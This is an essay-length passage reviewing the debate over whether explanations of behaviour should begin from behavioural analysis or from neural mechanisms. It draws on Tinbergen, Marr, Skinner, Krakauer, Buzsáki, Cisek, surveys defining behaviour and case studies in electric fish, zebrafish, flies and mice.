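# Should an explanation of behaviour start from principles of behaviour or from neural mechanisms?

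## What does it mean to explain a behaviour, and what is the disagreement?

Behaviour is, roughly, what a whole organism does in relation to its surroundings, such as a cat stalking, a bacterium swimming towards food or a person reaching for a glass of water. To explain a behaviour, researchers can watch and test the organism until they find regularities in what it does. They can also look for a neural mechanism, meaning the neurons, their connections and their activity, organised so that together they produce the behaviour. Many researchers do both, but neuroscientists, students of animal behaviour and philosophers disagree about which kind of work should guide the other. On the behaviour-first view, researchers should analyse a behaviour in its own terms before they seek its mechanisms. On the mechanism-first view, the study of neural parts can guide research from the start, and can correct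 or replace the behavioural categories that researchers began with.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "explain", because several explanations of the same behaviour can be true at once. Gomez-Marin's 2017 essay, *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, uses the example of a cat chasing a mouse all over a house. One child might say that the mouse caused the chase, and another that the cat is hungry. Almost any neuroscientist, Gomez-Marin writes, will think it obvious that the cat's brain caused it, and will want to find the circuit. Someone who asks what the chase is for will talk about catching prey and staying alive. An evolutionary biologist can reverse the neuroscientist's answer, because hunting also helped to shape the cat's brain over many generations.

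Gomez-Marin sorts explanations of behaviour using Aristotle's four causes. For a cat hunting a mouse, these are what the animal is made of (nerve, muscle, bone), what kind of thing it is (a predator), what sets the behaviour going (hunger, a scent, the sight of the mouse) and what the behaviour is for. He complains that scientists gave up on purposes, took the material for granted, lost interest in kinds, and now search only for what sets a behaviour going. A researcher who reports that circuit X causes behaviour Y has answered one good question about the cat, but it is easy to overlook the others.

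### Tinbergen's questions and Marr's levels

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), divided the field's work into four questions: causation, development, survival value and evolution. An example from Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, shows how they differ. Rodents run for cover when a hawk dives at them, but ignore a bird of similar size that flies straight over. Causation covers what happens outside and inside the animal between the sight of the hawk and the dash. Development covers how the individual rodent came to respond this way, through growth, learning or both. Survival value is easy to guess here, since a rodent that sits still gets eaten and one that bolts from every passing bird gets little chance to feed. Evolution covers the ancestral responses from which this one descends.

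Tinbergen wanted ethologists to give his four questions equal attention and to connect the answers (Beer, 2020, *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*). Research on neural circuits almost entirely addresses one of these questions, causation, so even a complete wiring diagram would leave most of the four unanswered.

David Marr, who worked on vision, proposed a different division in a 1982 book. He described any system that processes information at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the steps it takes, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr compared trying to understand perception through neurons alone to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. As Krakauer and colleagues explain, the bird's problem is to fly, flapping is how it does so, and feathers are part of the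 equipment. They add that bats fly without feathers, that birds can fly without flapping, and that someone who had only ever seen an ostrich feather would hardly infer that flight exists.

Marr's levels and Tinbergen's questions only partly overlap. Tinbergen's question about causation covers both the steps and the parts. His question about survival value is close to Marr's computational level. Shagrir and Bechtel's *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* stresses that this level concerns why a system computes something as well as what it computes. Marr's scheme leaves out development and evolution, but it includes a view on where to start, which Tinbergen's list does not. Marr thought it much harder to work out the steps from the hardware than from an analysis of the problem. Krakauer and colleagues make the same point with chess, which people can understand without knowing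 what the pieces are made of. If a set is too heavy for a child to lift, the child needs a lighter one, but the rules stay the same.

### How the dispute arose

The idea that a science of behaviour can do without the nervous system is older than Marr, and its best-known defender was the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, Skinner (1950) defined "theory" narrowly as an explanation of an observed fact by events somewhere else, at another level of observation and in other terms. Theories of learning could be neural, mental or conceptual. A psychologist might say that a rat presses a lever because a synapse has changed, because it expects food, or because of some variable in a model. Skinner did not deny that such events occur, and he was content for other sciences to study them. He objected that psychologists who attribute an act to an expectation or a synapse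 still have to explain the expectation or the synapse, and are likely to forget to do so. He also thought theories wasted effort, because most are eventually rejected and most of the research done to test them is discarded too.

Skinner instead proposed measuring the rate of a response, such as how often a pigeon pecks at a disc. The rate of pecking rose with learning, fell when the food stopped coming, and varied smoothly enough in a single bird that he saw no need to average over many. It did much better than several popular measures, which he rejected. The force of a response does not generally grow as an animal learns, and the delay before a pigeon pecks stays about the same when the bird is well fed, even though it sometimes fails to peck at all. With a measure like rate, Skinner argued, psychologists would feel little need for bonds and excitatory potentials.

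The ethologists also began from behaviour, but they watched animals in the wild and were willing to propose what lay inside them. In 1951 Tinbergen described instinct as a built-in motivational system that worked rather like a hydraulic device. Critics complained that this had no credible basis in physiology, and Beer reports that Tinbergen largely conceded the point. Tinbergen was as good an observer of behaviour as the field has had, yet careful observation did not lead him to the right mechanism. Other ethologists still hoped to find general principles. In 1976 Richard Dawkins suggested that behavioural evidence alone might reveal some of them, as breeding experiments had in genetics.

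Marr started from neural mechanisms. According to Krakauer and colleagues, he at first believed that studying the circuitry of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, could reveal how animals learn from their errors. He set out his levels of analysis later, partly as a criticism of neurophysiologists who recorded from cells and treated the recordings as an explanation.

New tools then revived the disagreement. Researchers can now pick out neurons by their genes, switch them on and off with light (a technique called optogenetics) and map every connection in a small nervous system. This control over neurons led to a standard experiment, the necessity and sufficiency test, in which researchers silence a circuit to see whether a behaviour stops and activate it to see whether the behaviour appears. Krakauer and colleagues worry that these methods have pushed behaviour to the margins,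 as a hasty addition to papers crammed with techniques. Gomez-Marin, a co-author of that article, is harsher in his own essay. He describes a typical neuroscience talk in which the speaker announces the neural mechanisms of some behaviour on the first slide, then spends at most one more slide on the behaviour itself.

### Behaviour-first without behaviourism

This can sound like a return to Skinner, and critics might fairly ask whether it is. Skinner and the behaviour-first researchers of 2017 agree that behaviour has an order of its own, which researchers can find without examining the brain. But Krakauer and colleagues then want to break behaviour down into component processes and the algorithms behind them. An algorithm here is an inner process that researchers infer from what the animal does rather than observe directly. In Krakauer's example, one can predict a person's progress in learning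 a movement from a learning rate and how much the person retains between attempts. Skinner would have recognised this as the Conceptual Nervous System. Behaviour-first researchers also intend to study the brain afterwards, whereas Skinner left that to others.

They also disagree about what counts as behaviour. Skinner chose responses such as pecking a disc or pressing a lever because they were easy to observe, repeat and count. Krakauer and colleagues think a response should not be called a behaviour until someone has established what it does for the animal in its natural life. By that standard, much twentieth-century learning research has not yet been shown to be about behaviour.

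Gomez-Marin goes further and directs the accusation at the circuit programme, which he calls "neuralism" and treats as an offshoot of behaviourism. He argues that behaviourists trusted only what they could observe, which in their day was outward movement. Modern instruments have made the inside of the animal nearly as observable, so neuroscientists now trust that instead. On his account, both groups think of behaviour as a process that runs from input to output. This is partly fair, but it fits the psychology of reflexes better than it fits Skinner, who insisted in 1950 that most of the behaviour he studied had no particular stimulus to set it off. The animal emits the behaviour, and the consequences change how often it does so. Skinner differs from the behaviour-first authors much more clearly in his refusal to look inside the animal than in his supposed belief in stimulus and response.

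### Three claims in one slogan

"Start from behaviour" can mean at least three things. It can be advice to study behaviour first, a claim that nobody can make sense of neural results without behavioural concepts, or a claim that some explanations of behaviour need no mechanism at all. People who accept one of these often reject another, and much of the argument goes wrong because people treat an objection to one as an objection to all three.

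Krakauer and colleagues defend the advice to study behaviour before neurons. They write that where the goal is to explain some behaviour, behavioural research is "for the most part, epistemologically prior", which means that one needs to know its results before one can know much about the neural basis. They also say that neural study is best done after behavioural work "in most cases". Because these claims are about what tends to work, a few discoveries made in the opposite order would not refute them. Krakauer still held this view in April 2026. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 339*, he treated Marr's levels mainly as a direction for a scientific project, in which one finds out what the behaviour is for, then how the animal solves the problem, and then looks for the neurons. He knew of few good examples of researchers who had started with the tissue and worked back to the algorithm.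 He was happy to have complete wiring maps as a library to consult once one has a hypothesis. Some of his colleagues say that they get hypotheses from the maps. Krakauer allowed that this might happen, but was not fully convinced.

That disagreement is empirical, and the history of the field could in principle settle it. The claim about interpretation instead depends on what a mechanism is. Krakauer and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher William Bechtel, for whom a mechanism is a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. On this definition, a researcher who does not know the function cannot tell which parts belong to the mechanism. Their example is the heartbeat. Heart cells beat but ion channels do not, and someone who described the channels without any notion of a rhythm would have no reason to pick out the facts about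 them that matter. In the interview, Krakauer gave running as a practical example. When an animal runs, its legs move, its breathing changes and its heart beats faster, and activity in the spinal cord may correlate with any of these. A researcher who finds a correlation with "running" therefore cannot tell what the activity relates to without first deciding which components of running are in question.

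This is the hardest of the three claims to reject outright, and it has some support on the mechanist side. Shagrir and Bechtel hold that work on a mechanism involves delineating the phenomenon to be explained, and they complain that philosophers of mechanism have not examined this task closely enough. But the fact that researchers need some description of the behaviour does not mean they need a good one, or that they must finish it before anyone records from a neuron. They might begin with a crude category, discover that it does not match the brain's organisation, and return with a better one. Krakauer and colleagues allow for this when they describe a loop in which neural findings inform the behavioural account. The mechanism-first side doubts that the loop has to begin with behaviour, or that most of the work in it has to be behavioural.

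The claim about completeness is the boldest. It has traditionally been made in cognitive science, which studies the mind as information processing. Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, describe a long period in which cognitive explanations were supposed to be distinct from and independent of mechanistic ones. Philosophers still disagree about this. *Bickle on Marr and Cognition*, a Middlebury page of course readings, lists Daniel Weiskopf among the "autonomists", who defend that independence, and Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver among the mechanists, who want a single account that spans all the levels.

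Krakauer and colleagues (2017) take a weaker position than the autonomists. They say that good behavioural experiments can be highly informative on their own, not that they provide a complete explanation, and they plainly admire the cases in which someone went on to find the circuit. They end by calling for pluralism, but they still rank behavioural work higher. They say it "provides understanding" while neural interventions test causality, and a neuroscientist may well feel that this gives behavioural work the more attractive role.

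By 2026 Krakauer was closer to the completeness claim, at least for some kinds of behaviour. He contrasted the knee jerk with a person's grasp of the word "justice". One can draw the knee jerk on a whiteboard, showing how the tap stretches a muscle, sensory fibres signal to the spinal cord, and motor neurons there make the muscle contract. Anyone who follows the drawing feels that they understand the reflex. Krakauer doubts that a drawing of neurons will ever give people the same feeling about "justice". For such things we may have to learn which parts of the brain must be intact and otherwise discuss the behaviour at its own level, much as we follow the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem through mathematics and not through the brain of Andrew Wiles, who found it. He expects that psychology will never be reduced to neuroscience, but he also said that he did not want to curtail work at any level.

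The comparison with Fermat is weaker than it looks. Mathematics explains why the proof is valid but not why Wiles found one when so many capable people had failed, which is the question about behaviour. The feeling of understanding also depends partly on us, so a diagram too large for anyone to take in might still be a correct and full account of how a person comes to understand a word.

Gomez-Marin's position does not fit neatly under any one of the three. He complains that most neuroscientists call whatever they like "a behaviour", as long as they can quantify it, and then rush to dissect its supposed neural basis. He asks instead for principles of behaviour, meaning general regularities in what organisms do and the conditions they face, stated without naming the parts responsible. This is more than advice about which to study first, because such principles would be worth having even if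 nobody ever traced a circuit. But he does not say that they would be enough. He describes neural research and a theory of behaviour as two pillars, and an account of their relation as the bridge. He tells readers to call it behavioural chauvinism if they wish, since brains are for behaviour, but some pages later he closes by refusing to answer neural chauvinism with behavioural chauvinism.

### The reductionist reply

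The philosopher John Bickle puts the opposing case most bluntly, arguing for a "ruthless reductionism" that ties behaviour directly to molecules and cells. His favourite evidence comes from memory research. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle, 2021) reviews the experiments that first linked the protein CREB to memory consolidation, and counts them among the successes of molecular and cellular cognition, the field that produced them. Bickle agrees with Marr that the neurophysiologists of Marr's day were only describing and had not yet explained anything. But he thinks this criticism is now out of date, because neuroscientists have moved beyond recording to intervening in molecules and cells, and they explain cognition by showing what those interventions do.

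Many defenders of mechanisms would not go so far. Bickle himself treats "mechanism" and "ruthless reductionism" as rival accounts of the CREB work. Mechanists keep Marr's levels but deny that they are independent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they treat levels as different simplifying descriptions within one integrated model. On that view, a behavioural account is a real but incomplete part of the explanation.

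Bickle has since moved away from levels altogether. Bickle, De Sousa and Silva wrote in 2022 that ruthless reductionism described the first two decades of their field, and that newer research tools had widened what experimenters do. They also sketch a "levels-less" picture of the behaving organism, which they hope will let everyone escape the dispute over reduction. If there are no levels, it makes no sense to ask which one to start from.

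Researchers who put behaviour first are unlikely to accept that solution, because their main complaint does not depend on levels. Krakauer and colleagues say that knowing how to change something is different from understanding it, and that someone could know exactly which neurons switch a behaviour on and still be unable to write the rules for a robot that would do the same. Bickle thinks that an experiment which changes a memory by changing a molecule has already begun to explain the memory, while Krakauer and colleagues think it has only shown how to change the memory.

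## Does behaviour have to be defined before its mechanisms are studied?

If researchers should study behaviour before they look for its mechanisms, they presumably need to know what behaviour is. Biologists who asked their colleagues to define it got very different answers, and many of the colleagues contradicted themselves, even though most researchers feel they know what behaviour is.

### What researchers count as behaviour

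Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009), in *Behavioural biologists do not agree on what constitutes behaviour*, searched textbooks, dictionaries and journals and found more than 25 definitions that differed in what they would include, as well as over 100 sources that should have defined behaviour but did not. Tinbergen (1955) defined it as "the total movements made by the intact animal". Another text defined it as "what an animal does", which would include breathing and dying.

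They then surveyed members of three scientific societies, two concerned with animal behaviour and one with plant neurobiology. The 174 people who gave usable answers, 124 of them professionals in the field, judged 20 test cases and 13 general statements about behaviour. The table shows eight of the cases. The score is the average answer, with "unsure" counted as half a yes. The last column shows whether the case counts as behaviour under the definition that Levitis and colleagues later proposed.

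| Case | Approval | Behaviour under the proposed definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Geese fly in V formations | 99% | Yes |
| A person decides to do nothing tomorrow if it rains | 81% | No |
| A dog salivates before feeding time | 75% | Yes |
| A sponge pumps water to gather food | 74% | Yes |
| A plant bends its leaves towards light | 48% | Yes |
| A person's heart beats harder after a nightmare | 34% | Unclear |
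| A person sweats in hot air | 24% | No |
| A cat produces insulin | 14% | No |

Respondents did not agree unanimously on any case or statement. Levitis and colleagues counted a contradiction whenever someone classified a case as behaviour but also accepted a general statement that excluded it. By that count, 52% of all respondents contradicted themselves, as did 51% of the professionals.

Sponges account for much of this. Of the 24 people who agreed that behaviour always works through muscles, 18 also accepted that a sponge pumping water is behaving, although sponges have no muscles or nervous system. If the majority is right about sponges, some behaviour has no neural mechanism, and defining behaviour as whatever nervous systems produce is too narrow.

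Almost all respondents counted geese flying in a V as behaviour, although 31% said that only individuals can behave. A goose can't form a V alone, but the two answers may not conflict much, since someone could regard the V as many birds each choosing where to fly. A researcher who sees it that way would look for the mechanism inside each goose, while one who sees the V as behaviour of the flock would also look at how the geese interact.

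Based on these answers, Levitis and colleagues propose defining behaviour as the "internally coordinated responses (actions or inactions)" of whole living organisms, singly or in groups, to internal or external stimuli. They exclude responses that are easier to understand as development, such as a rabbit growing thicker fur for the winter. They also exclude thinking, although about 80% of their respondents counted it as behaviour, because they regard information processing as something behaviour depends on rather than behaviour itself. That decision is defensible, but it doesn't follow from the survey results.

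Sweating falls outside the definition because events in cells, tissues and organs explain it well enough, but an overheated person's move into the shade counts as behaviour. This distinction seems sensible, but drawing it requires some knowledge of how the response comes about. Levitis and colleagues could not say whether a pounding heart counts as behaviour, because it may or may not result from coordination across the whole body. They wanted a definition that would keep behaviour separate from its mechanisms, but in borderline cases nobody can apply it without knowing something about those mechanisms.

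### Consistent people who contradict themselves

Calhoun and El Hady (2023), in *Everyone knows what behavior is but they just don't agree on it*, put a similar question to a wider group. They analysed complete responses from 455 people, including neuroscientists, engineers, ecologists and scholars in the humanities, who answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each of 48 questions. On 43 of the questions, fewer than 80% of people gave the same answer. Whether a computer program can behave was among the most disputed questions. Some of this disagreement is by design, because Calhoun and El Hady first tested their questions on experts and made sure that none drew the same answer from everyone. The result therefore shows that people disagree on many points, but it does not measure how often researchers disagree in their ordinary work.

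They then grouped the questions, and separately the people, by how similar the patterns of replies were. The questions fell into six groups, which they treat as six kinds of definition, concerning reflexes, actions, the animal's mind, movement, things other than animals, and cognition. The people fell into seven "archetypes". Three are broad, though one of these leans towards movement and another limits behaviour to animals. A fourth restricts behaviour to what animals do with their muscles. The other three favour cognition, well-understood animal behaviours, and animals acting with intentions. People of the broadest type said yes to 94% of the questions about reflexes, while those who favoured cognition said yes to only 19%. Calhoun and El Hady admit that they could have divided the groups differently and got a different number, so the exact number matters little.

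Answers differed with academic training, though not always as expected. Molecular neuroscientists answered more like cognitive neuroscientists than like people who study circuits.

Calhoun and El Hady also report that individuals are largely consistent, and they contrast this with the earlier survey. The two results are compatible because the teams tested different things. Levitis and colleagues looked for logical contradictions, while Calhoun and El Hady tested whether a statistical model could predict some of a person's replies from that person's other replies. The model was right 63% of the time on average, which is better than chance but leaves a lot unpredicted. People can also contradict themselves in predictable ways. Among those who thought that behaviour requires muscles, three in four accepted the sponge example, so a model that had learned this pattern would predict the contradiction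 and usually be right. The later survey gives good evidence that people's answers are related and that their disagreements are more than noise, but it does not show that they hold coherent definitions.

Levitis and colleagues concede that biologists are rarely unsure in practice whether to call something behaviour, and a neuroscientist can learn how mice run without settling whether what a sponge does counts. It is harder to decide what counts as *a* behaviour, that is, which stretch of an animal's continuous activity to pick out and what to call it. Neuroscientists have to decide this in every experiment.

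### How a bad category can spoil the neural work

Gomez-Marin complains that many neuroscientists settle for any category that lets them "put a number on behavior". Suppose a laboratory records how long a mouse stays still and calls this fear. Mice also keep still when they rest or listen. Neurons whose activity follows the stillness score might be related to any of these states, and recording from ten times as many neurons might not show which.

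Krakauer and colleagues explain that the mistake is so easy to make because animals move all the time, respond to nearly everything around them, and give no sign of where one behaviour ends and the next begins. Almost any stimulus will therefore produce a measurable response in the body and another in the brain. Researchers who correlate the two may believe they are studying behaviour when they are measuring only a response to a stimulus. If the task is artificial enough, they may even be recording patterns of neural activity that the animal never uses in its natural life.

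One remedy is to find out first what the animal does when it can move freely. Researchers who watched young zebrafish hunt found that the fish turn both eyes inward when they detect prey, and do so in no other behaviour. In a later experiment, they held a fish still in agar, a stiff jelly, and showed it dots on a small screen as artificial prey. If its eyes turned inward, the fish was probably treating the dots as food. Without the earlier work, the researchers might have thought a twitch of the tail was just as good a sign.

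Calhoun and El Hady write that experimenters studying decisions often fix an animal's head in place and let it choose by licking one of two spouts. They cite work by Eisenreich and colleagues, who found that macaques avoided risk when they could move around freely to forage, whereas macaques that gamble on a computer screen usually appear to seek it. A neuroscientist who recorded only from the monkeys at the screen, and called the behaviour "risky choice", could easily try to explain a taste for risk that depends on the apparatus.

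The most detailed case concerns weakly electric fish, which produce a rapidly oscillating electric field and sense changes in it through receptors in the skin. *Novel Functions of Feedback in Electrosensory Processing* explains that prey alter the field because they conduct electricity differently from the surrounding water, and that the field of another fish alters it too. Each nerve fibre from the receptors splits into three branches, which run to three parallel maps of the body surface in the hindbrain.

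When two of these fish meet and their fields oscillate at nearly the same frequency, each interferes with the other's ability to sense objects, so both shift their frequencies apart. In 1963 Watanabe and Takeda found a simple way to produce this response. They picked up a fish's own field in a small tank, changed the frequency slightly and played it back, and the fish shifted its frequency away from the signal. Because experimenters could precisely control the signal and measure the response, Walter Heiligenberg was later able to trace the circuit from the receptors to the organ that produces the field. Krakauer and colleagues call the result perhaps the most complete account of any vertebrate circuit.

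After that success, researchers usually studied the electric sense by distorting the field across the whole fish. Many of them wanted to know how the fish finds food, but for years they were studying how it communicates, because a fish interprets a whole-body distortion as a signal from another fish. Prey distort the field over only a small patch of skin. This became clear only after another group tracked hunting fish in three dimensions and computed the signal the brain would receive from each prey animal. When experimenters then applied small, local distortions like those of prey, they found that the hindbrain filtered them differently from the whole-body ones.

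This is strong evidence that a mistaken category can hide a mechanism, even in a field that took behaviour seriously. But Heiligenberg's circuit was still correct as an account of how fish avoid jamming. Krakauer and colleagues also allow that the discoverers of the jamming response may first have encountered it as a mere response to a stimulus, which Krakauer and colleagues say should not be called a behaviour. If so, researchers began with an artificial response, found out what it was for, and ended with an excellent account of the circuit.

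The newer categories, in which local signals tell a fish where things are and whole-body signals are for communication, may also need revising. *Spatial coding of conspecifics in the electrosensory system* reports that hindbrain neurons, taken together, could distinguish every pair of positions tested for a simulated second fish. A fish probably needs to know where its neighbour is as well as what that neighbour is signalling.

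### Should the brain supply the categories?

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki draws the opposite conclusion from the poor state of behavioural categories. He wrote his argument in 2001 and published it unrevised, with a new introduction, as *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (Buzsáki, 2020). He complains that neuroscientists took words such as "attention", "volition" and "imagination" from philosophy and psychology and now search the brain for the place where each one happens, although nobody has shown that the brain is divided up that way.

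His imaginary example is a scanning study of greed. Three brain regions become active when people perform a greedy task, and the researchers announce that these regions are involved in greed. Critics can reply that the task measured selfishness or stinginess instead, and no scan can show who is right, because nobody agreed beforehand what would count as greed. The word may not even refer to the same behaviour in another language.

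Buzsáki encountered this problem while studying theta oscillations, a slow rhythm in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. His teacher Endre Grastyán, who worked with cats, thought the rhythm accompanied the orienting response, in which an animal turns its attention to something new. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who worked with rats, thought it accompanied voluntary movement. Buzsáki and others tried to refute Vanderwolf by finding the rhythm in animals that were not moving, but each time they were told that the animal must have been planning to move. Other researchers suggested many more candidates. After fifty years and hundreds of experiments, the field had still not agreed on a term for what the rhythm accompanied.

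Buzsáki therefore wanted neuroscientists to build a vocabulary for behaviour out of the brain's own activity. He proposed that they record many neurons at once and predict each neuron's firing twice, once from a behavioural variable such as the animal's position and once from the firing of the other neurons. The difference in accuracy between the two predictions measures the error in the behavioural description. If position predicts the firing about as well as the other neurons do, it describes the group's activity well. If it does much worse, something else is affecting the neurons, perhaps a smell or a past experience.

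This would be a useful test, but somebody still has to think of "position" before anyone can test it. A large gap shows that a term is missing but gives little help in finding it. The history of theta research is also awkward evidence for starting with the brain. Researchers began with a well-defined neural event, then spent half a century looking for the matching behaviour. Buzsáki blames the psychological vocabulary they had to choose from, and he may be right. But behaviour-first researchers could cite the same history as a warning against starting with the brain. By 2020 Buzsáki had come to think that better technology cannot rescue the field without theory.

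Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) replied to Buzsáki in the same journal with *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*. Poeppel had also co-written the 2017 article by Krakauer and colleagues, which advised studying behaviour first in most cases. Poeppel and Adolfi agree that many brain-scanning studies are bad, but think Buzsáki has chosen easy targets, such as "greed" and "volition", which are everyday words of a kind that good psychologists have moved on from. Language researchers work with units such as the syllable and the distinctive feature (a property of a speech sound, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate). They support these units with comparisons between languages, studies of how children learn to speak and the effects of brain injury. Researchers have since recorded neural activity that corresponds to some of these units.

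On this view, the task is to align two sets of categories, neither of which has automatic authority over the other. Poeppel and Adolfi compare this to the relation between physics and chemistry around 1900. Physicists had to change their concepts considerably before the two fields would fit together, because chemistry did not simply reduce to the physics of the day.

Poeppel and Adolfi also doubt that anyone starts from the brain. The barn owl locates its prey in the dark by sound, and certain neurons in its brain receive signals through fibres of systematically different lengths. Researchers have a reason to measure those lengths if they want to know how the owl locates sounds, but no particular reason if they only ask what the neurons are for. Poeppel and Adolfi find the same pattern in Buzsáki's own writing and call it the "implementation sandwich", in which a description of neurons sits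 between two layers of psychology that explain why those neurons matter. For example, he describes a certain burst of activity in the hippocampus as a way for the animal to explore its options.

This is a good reply to the claim that brain data alone can generate behavioural categories. It is less effective against the weaker claim that brain data can show a category to be wrong, and Poeppel and Adolfi accept that research which starts from the brain sometimes works. Their best example also comes from an area where psychologists already had unusually good categories, so "attention" may not be as good a category as "syllable".

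Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, argues that behaviour does not have to be defined before its mechanisms are studied. In the usual scheme, perception supplies information to cognition, which then directs action. By his account, this scheme goes back to philosophers who believed in a non-physical mind and had to explain how it received information from the world and acted on it. Neuroscientists gave up the non-physical mind but kept the scheme, which has not fitted the brain well. For decades, researchers argued over whether the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the head, represents what a monkey is attending to or what it intends to do. The scheme required them to choose, because it treats attention as part of the input and intention as part of the output. Cisek thinks the region helps to select among the actions open to the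 animal, and that the dispute came from the scheme's categories.

Cisek takes his replacement categories from evolution. Natural selection can only modify animals that already work, whereas an engineer can decide what a machine must do and then design a part for each job. Cisek therefore starts with very simple ancestors and adds each new ability in the order in which it appeared, as a specialisation of something older. He treats behaviour as an extension of metabolism, in which an organism regulates its internal state by acting on its surroundings. In his account, object recognition is a specialised part of choosing what to do, and "attention" is not a biological category at all. He divides "decision making" into several processes that arose at different times in different circuits, such as choosing between sleeping and waking, between approach and avoidance, or between one reach of the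 arm and another.

Cisek offers this as a sketch and expects some of it to be wrong. It also covers little of what interests psychologists about people. Many of his new categories, including approach, avoidance and exploration, describe what an animal does in its surroundings, and he uses anatomy and evolutionary history to decide which descriptions of this kind to keep. This is a real alternative to inherited psychology, but it still needs people who know how animals live, so it is not quite a case of using neural evidence to correct descriptions of behaviour.

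### Letting an algorithm divide up the movement

Some researchers hope to avoid the argument by recording everything an animal does and letting a computer find the units. Berman reviews this work in *Measuring behavior across scales* (2018) and says the largest difficulties are conceptual, because someone must decide how to quantify an animal's movements. The method in *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely moving fruit flies* (Berman, Choi and colleagues, 2014) shows where researchers make those decisions.

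They filmed single flies from above as the flies walked around a dish. A program cut the fly out of each frame and rotated it to face the same way. It then reduced the picture to 50 numbers, each measuring how strongly the frame shows one common pattern of variation in the fly's posture. A single frame cannot distinguish a raised leg from a leg in the middle of a step, so the program then analysed how those numbers changed over time. It calculated how strongly each of the 50 was oscillating at each of 25 frequencies around each moment, which gave 1,250 numbers per moment.

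Another algorithm placed all these instants on a flat map, with similar movements close together. The flies kept returning to the same movements, so some parts of the map were crowded and others were nearly empty. The program smoothed the crowded parts into hills and the emptier parts into valleys, drew boundaries along the valleys, and counted each hill as one behaviour. The team found more than 100 behaviours, and the flies spent roughly half their time performing one of them. People watched the clips from each hill only at the end, to give the behaviours names such as running or a kind of grooming.

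The researchers did not give the program a definition of grooming, which is a real advance on scoring by eye, but they had already made choices that shaped the map. They kept the flies on the ground, so flight could not appear on it. They rotated and centred each picture, which discarded the fly's position and any sign of what it was approaching. The frequencies they chose determined which movements were too slow to register. They also smoothed the map, and less smoothing would have produced more hills.

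In *Mapping sub-second structure in mouse behavior* (2015), Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues filmed mice with a depth camera and fitted a model which assumes that movement consists of short blocks, each with a characteristic motion and a certain probability of following another. They call these blocks syllables, and each typically lasts a fraction of a second. A setting in the model controls how readily it switches between blocks, so the researchers have to justify a timescale. A 2024 successor, *Keypoint-MoSeq* by Weinreb and colleagues, uses body points that software locates in video. The estimated points jitter, and cruder methods can register the jitter as a change of action. The new model is designed to separate the two, though the user still decides which points to track.

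There is some evidence that the syllables are more than a convenient way to describe movement. Markowitz and colleagues recorded from part of the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in selecting actions, while mice explored freely. The activity carried information about which syllable a mouse was performing and in what order. When the team damaged the region, the mice no longer put their syllables together in appropriate sequences. So categories defined from movement alone corresponded to something in the brain, which no one achieved with theta.

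In 2017, Krakauer and colleagues were sceptical of the general approach, predicting that machine learning on huge behavioural datasets would not reveal what a behaviour is for, how it develops or how it evolved. They have a point about function. When Calhoun and El Hady asked whether reaching for a virtual tree in a headset is the same behaviour as reaching for a real one, their respondents divided about equally between yes, no and maybe. An algorithm given only the arm's movements will treat the two reaches as the same. That may be right, but the algorithm has no information about what each reach is for. This omission hardly matters to a researcher who wants to know how the brain controls the arm, but it is serious for one who wants to know why the person reached.

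### Is a working definition enough?

Most people in this dispute accept that definitions will change. Levitis and colleagues call them "in a sense arbitrary and dynamic". Calhoun and El Hady do not want a single agreed definition, and ask only that researchers say which one they are using. So it would be reasonable to begin with a rough category, look for the mechanism, and revise the category when the results do not fit.

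The electric fish research suggests that this can work. Researchers started with a category that was too coarse, learned how prey alter the fish's electric field, and corrected the category while keeping the circuit they had already identified. But the approach can also fail for a very long time, as the theta research suggests, since researchers there constantly revised their terms and still did not converge. I think the difference is that the claim about electric fish was easier to test, not that either field had a better definition at the start. Anyone could measure the distortion that a prey animal makes and compare it with the one in the laboratory. In the theta research, once a motionless rat could count as planning to move, no recording could show that theta had nothing to do with voluntary movement.

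So a working definition has to be specific enough for an experiment to count against it. The inward turn of the zebrafish's eyes meets that standard, but "attention" often does not. Researchers could meet it before they knew what a behaviour was for, so it is less demanding than what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. Gomez-Marin finds that the usual neuroscience talk falls short even of this standard.

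It also leaves open which category to revise when behaviour and brain fail to match. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* points out that either the behavioural or the neural category may be wrong, and gives the example of naturalists who once classed whales as fish because they live in water. Naturalists later rejected that classification because it conflicted with the tree of life. Neuroscience has no equally trusted standard for correcting its categories. Because decisions occur in many separate circuits, Cisek concludes that "decision making" is not one thing. If all those circuits turned out to follow the same rule of choice, there would be a good reason to keep the term.

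## What do we learn by recording neurons or switching them on and off?

A young zebrafish turns its eyes inward when it starts to hunt, which gives researchers a clear sign that a hunt has begun. Antinucci, Folgueira and Bianco (2019), in *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, built a necessity and sufficiency test around this movement. They looked for neurons that became active when a fish began to hunt, not simply whenever it saw prey. Stimulating these neurons also had to make a fish hunt when there was nothing to catch.

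### A test in zebrafish, step by step

The team first recorded neurons in eight fish, held in a jelly that left their eyes and tails free, while showing them small moving spots. A microscope picked up the glow of a protein that brightens when a neuron is active. The fish did not hunt every spot, so the team could compare a neuron's activity when a fish hunted with its activity when a fish saw the same spot and did nothing. This let them distinguish activity linked to hunting from activity linked to seeing the spot. Some neurons responded to the spot itself. Others stayed fairly quiet until the eyes turned inward, and many of these were in the pretectum, a region next to the optic tectum, the main visual centre of the fish's brain.

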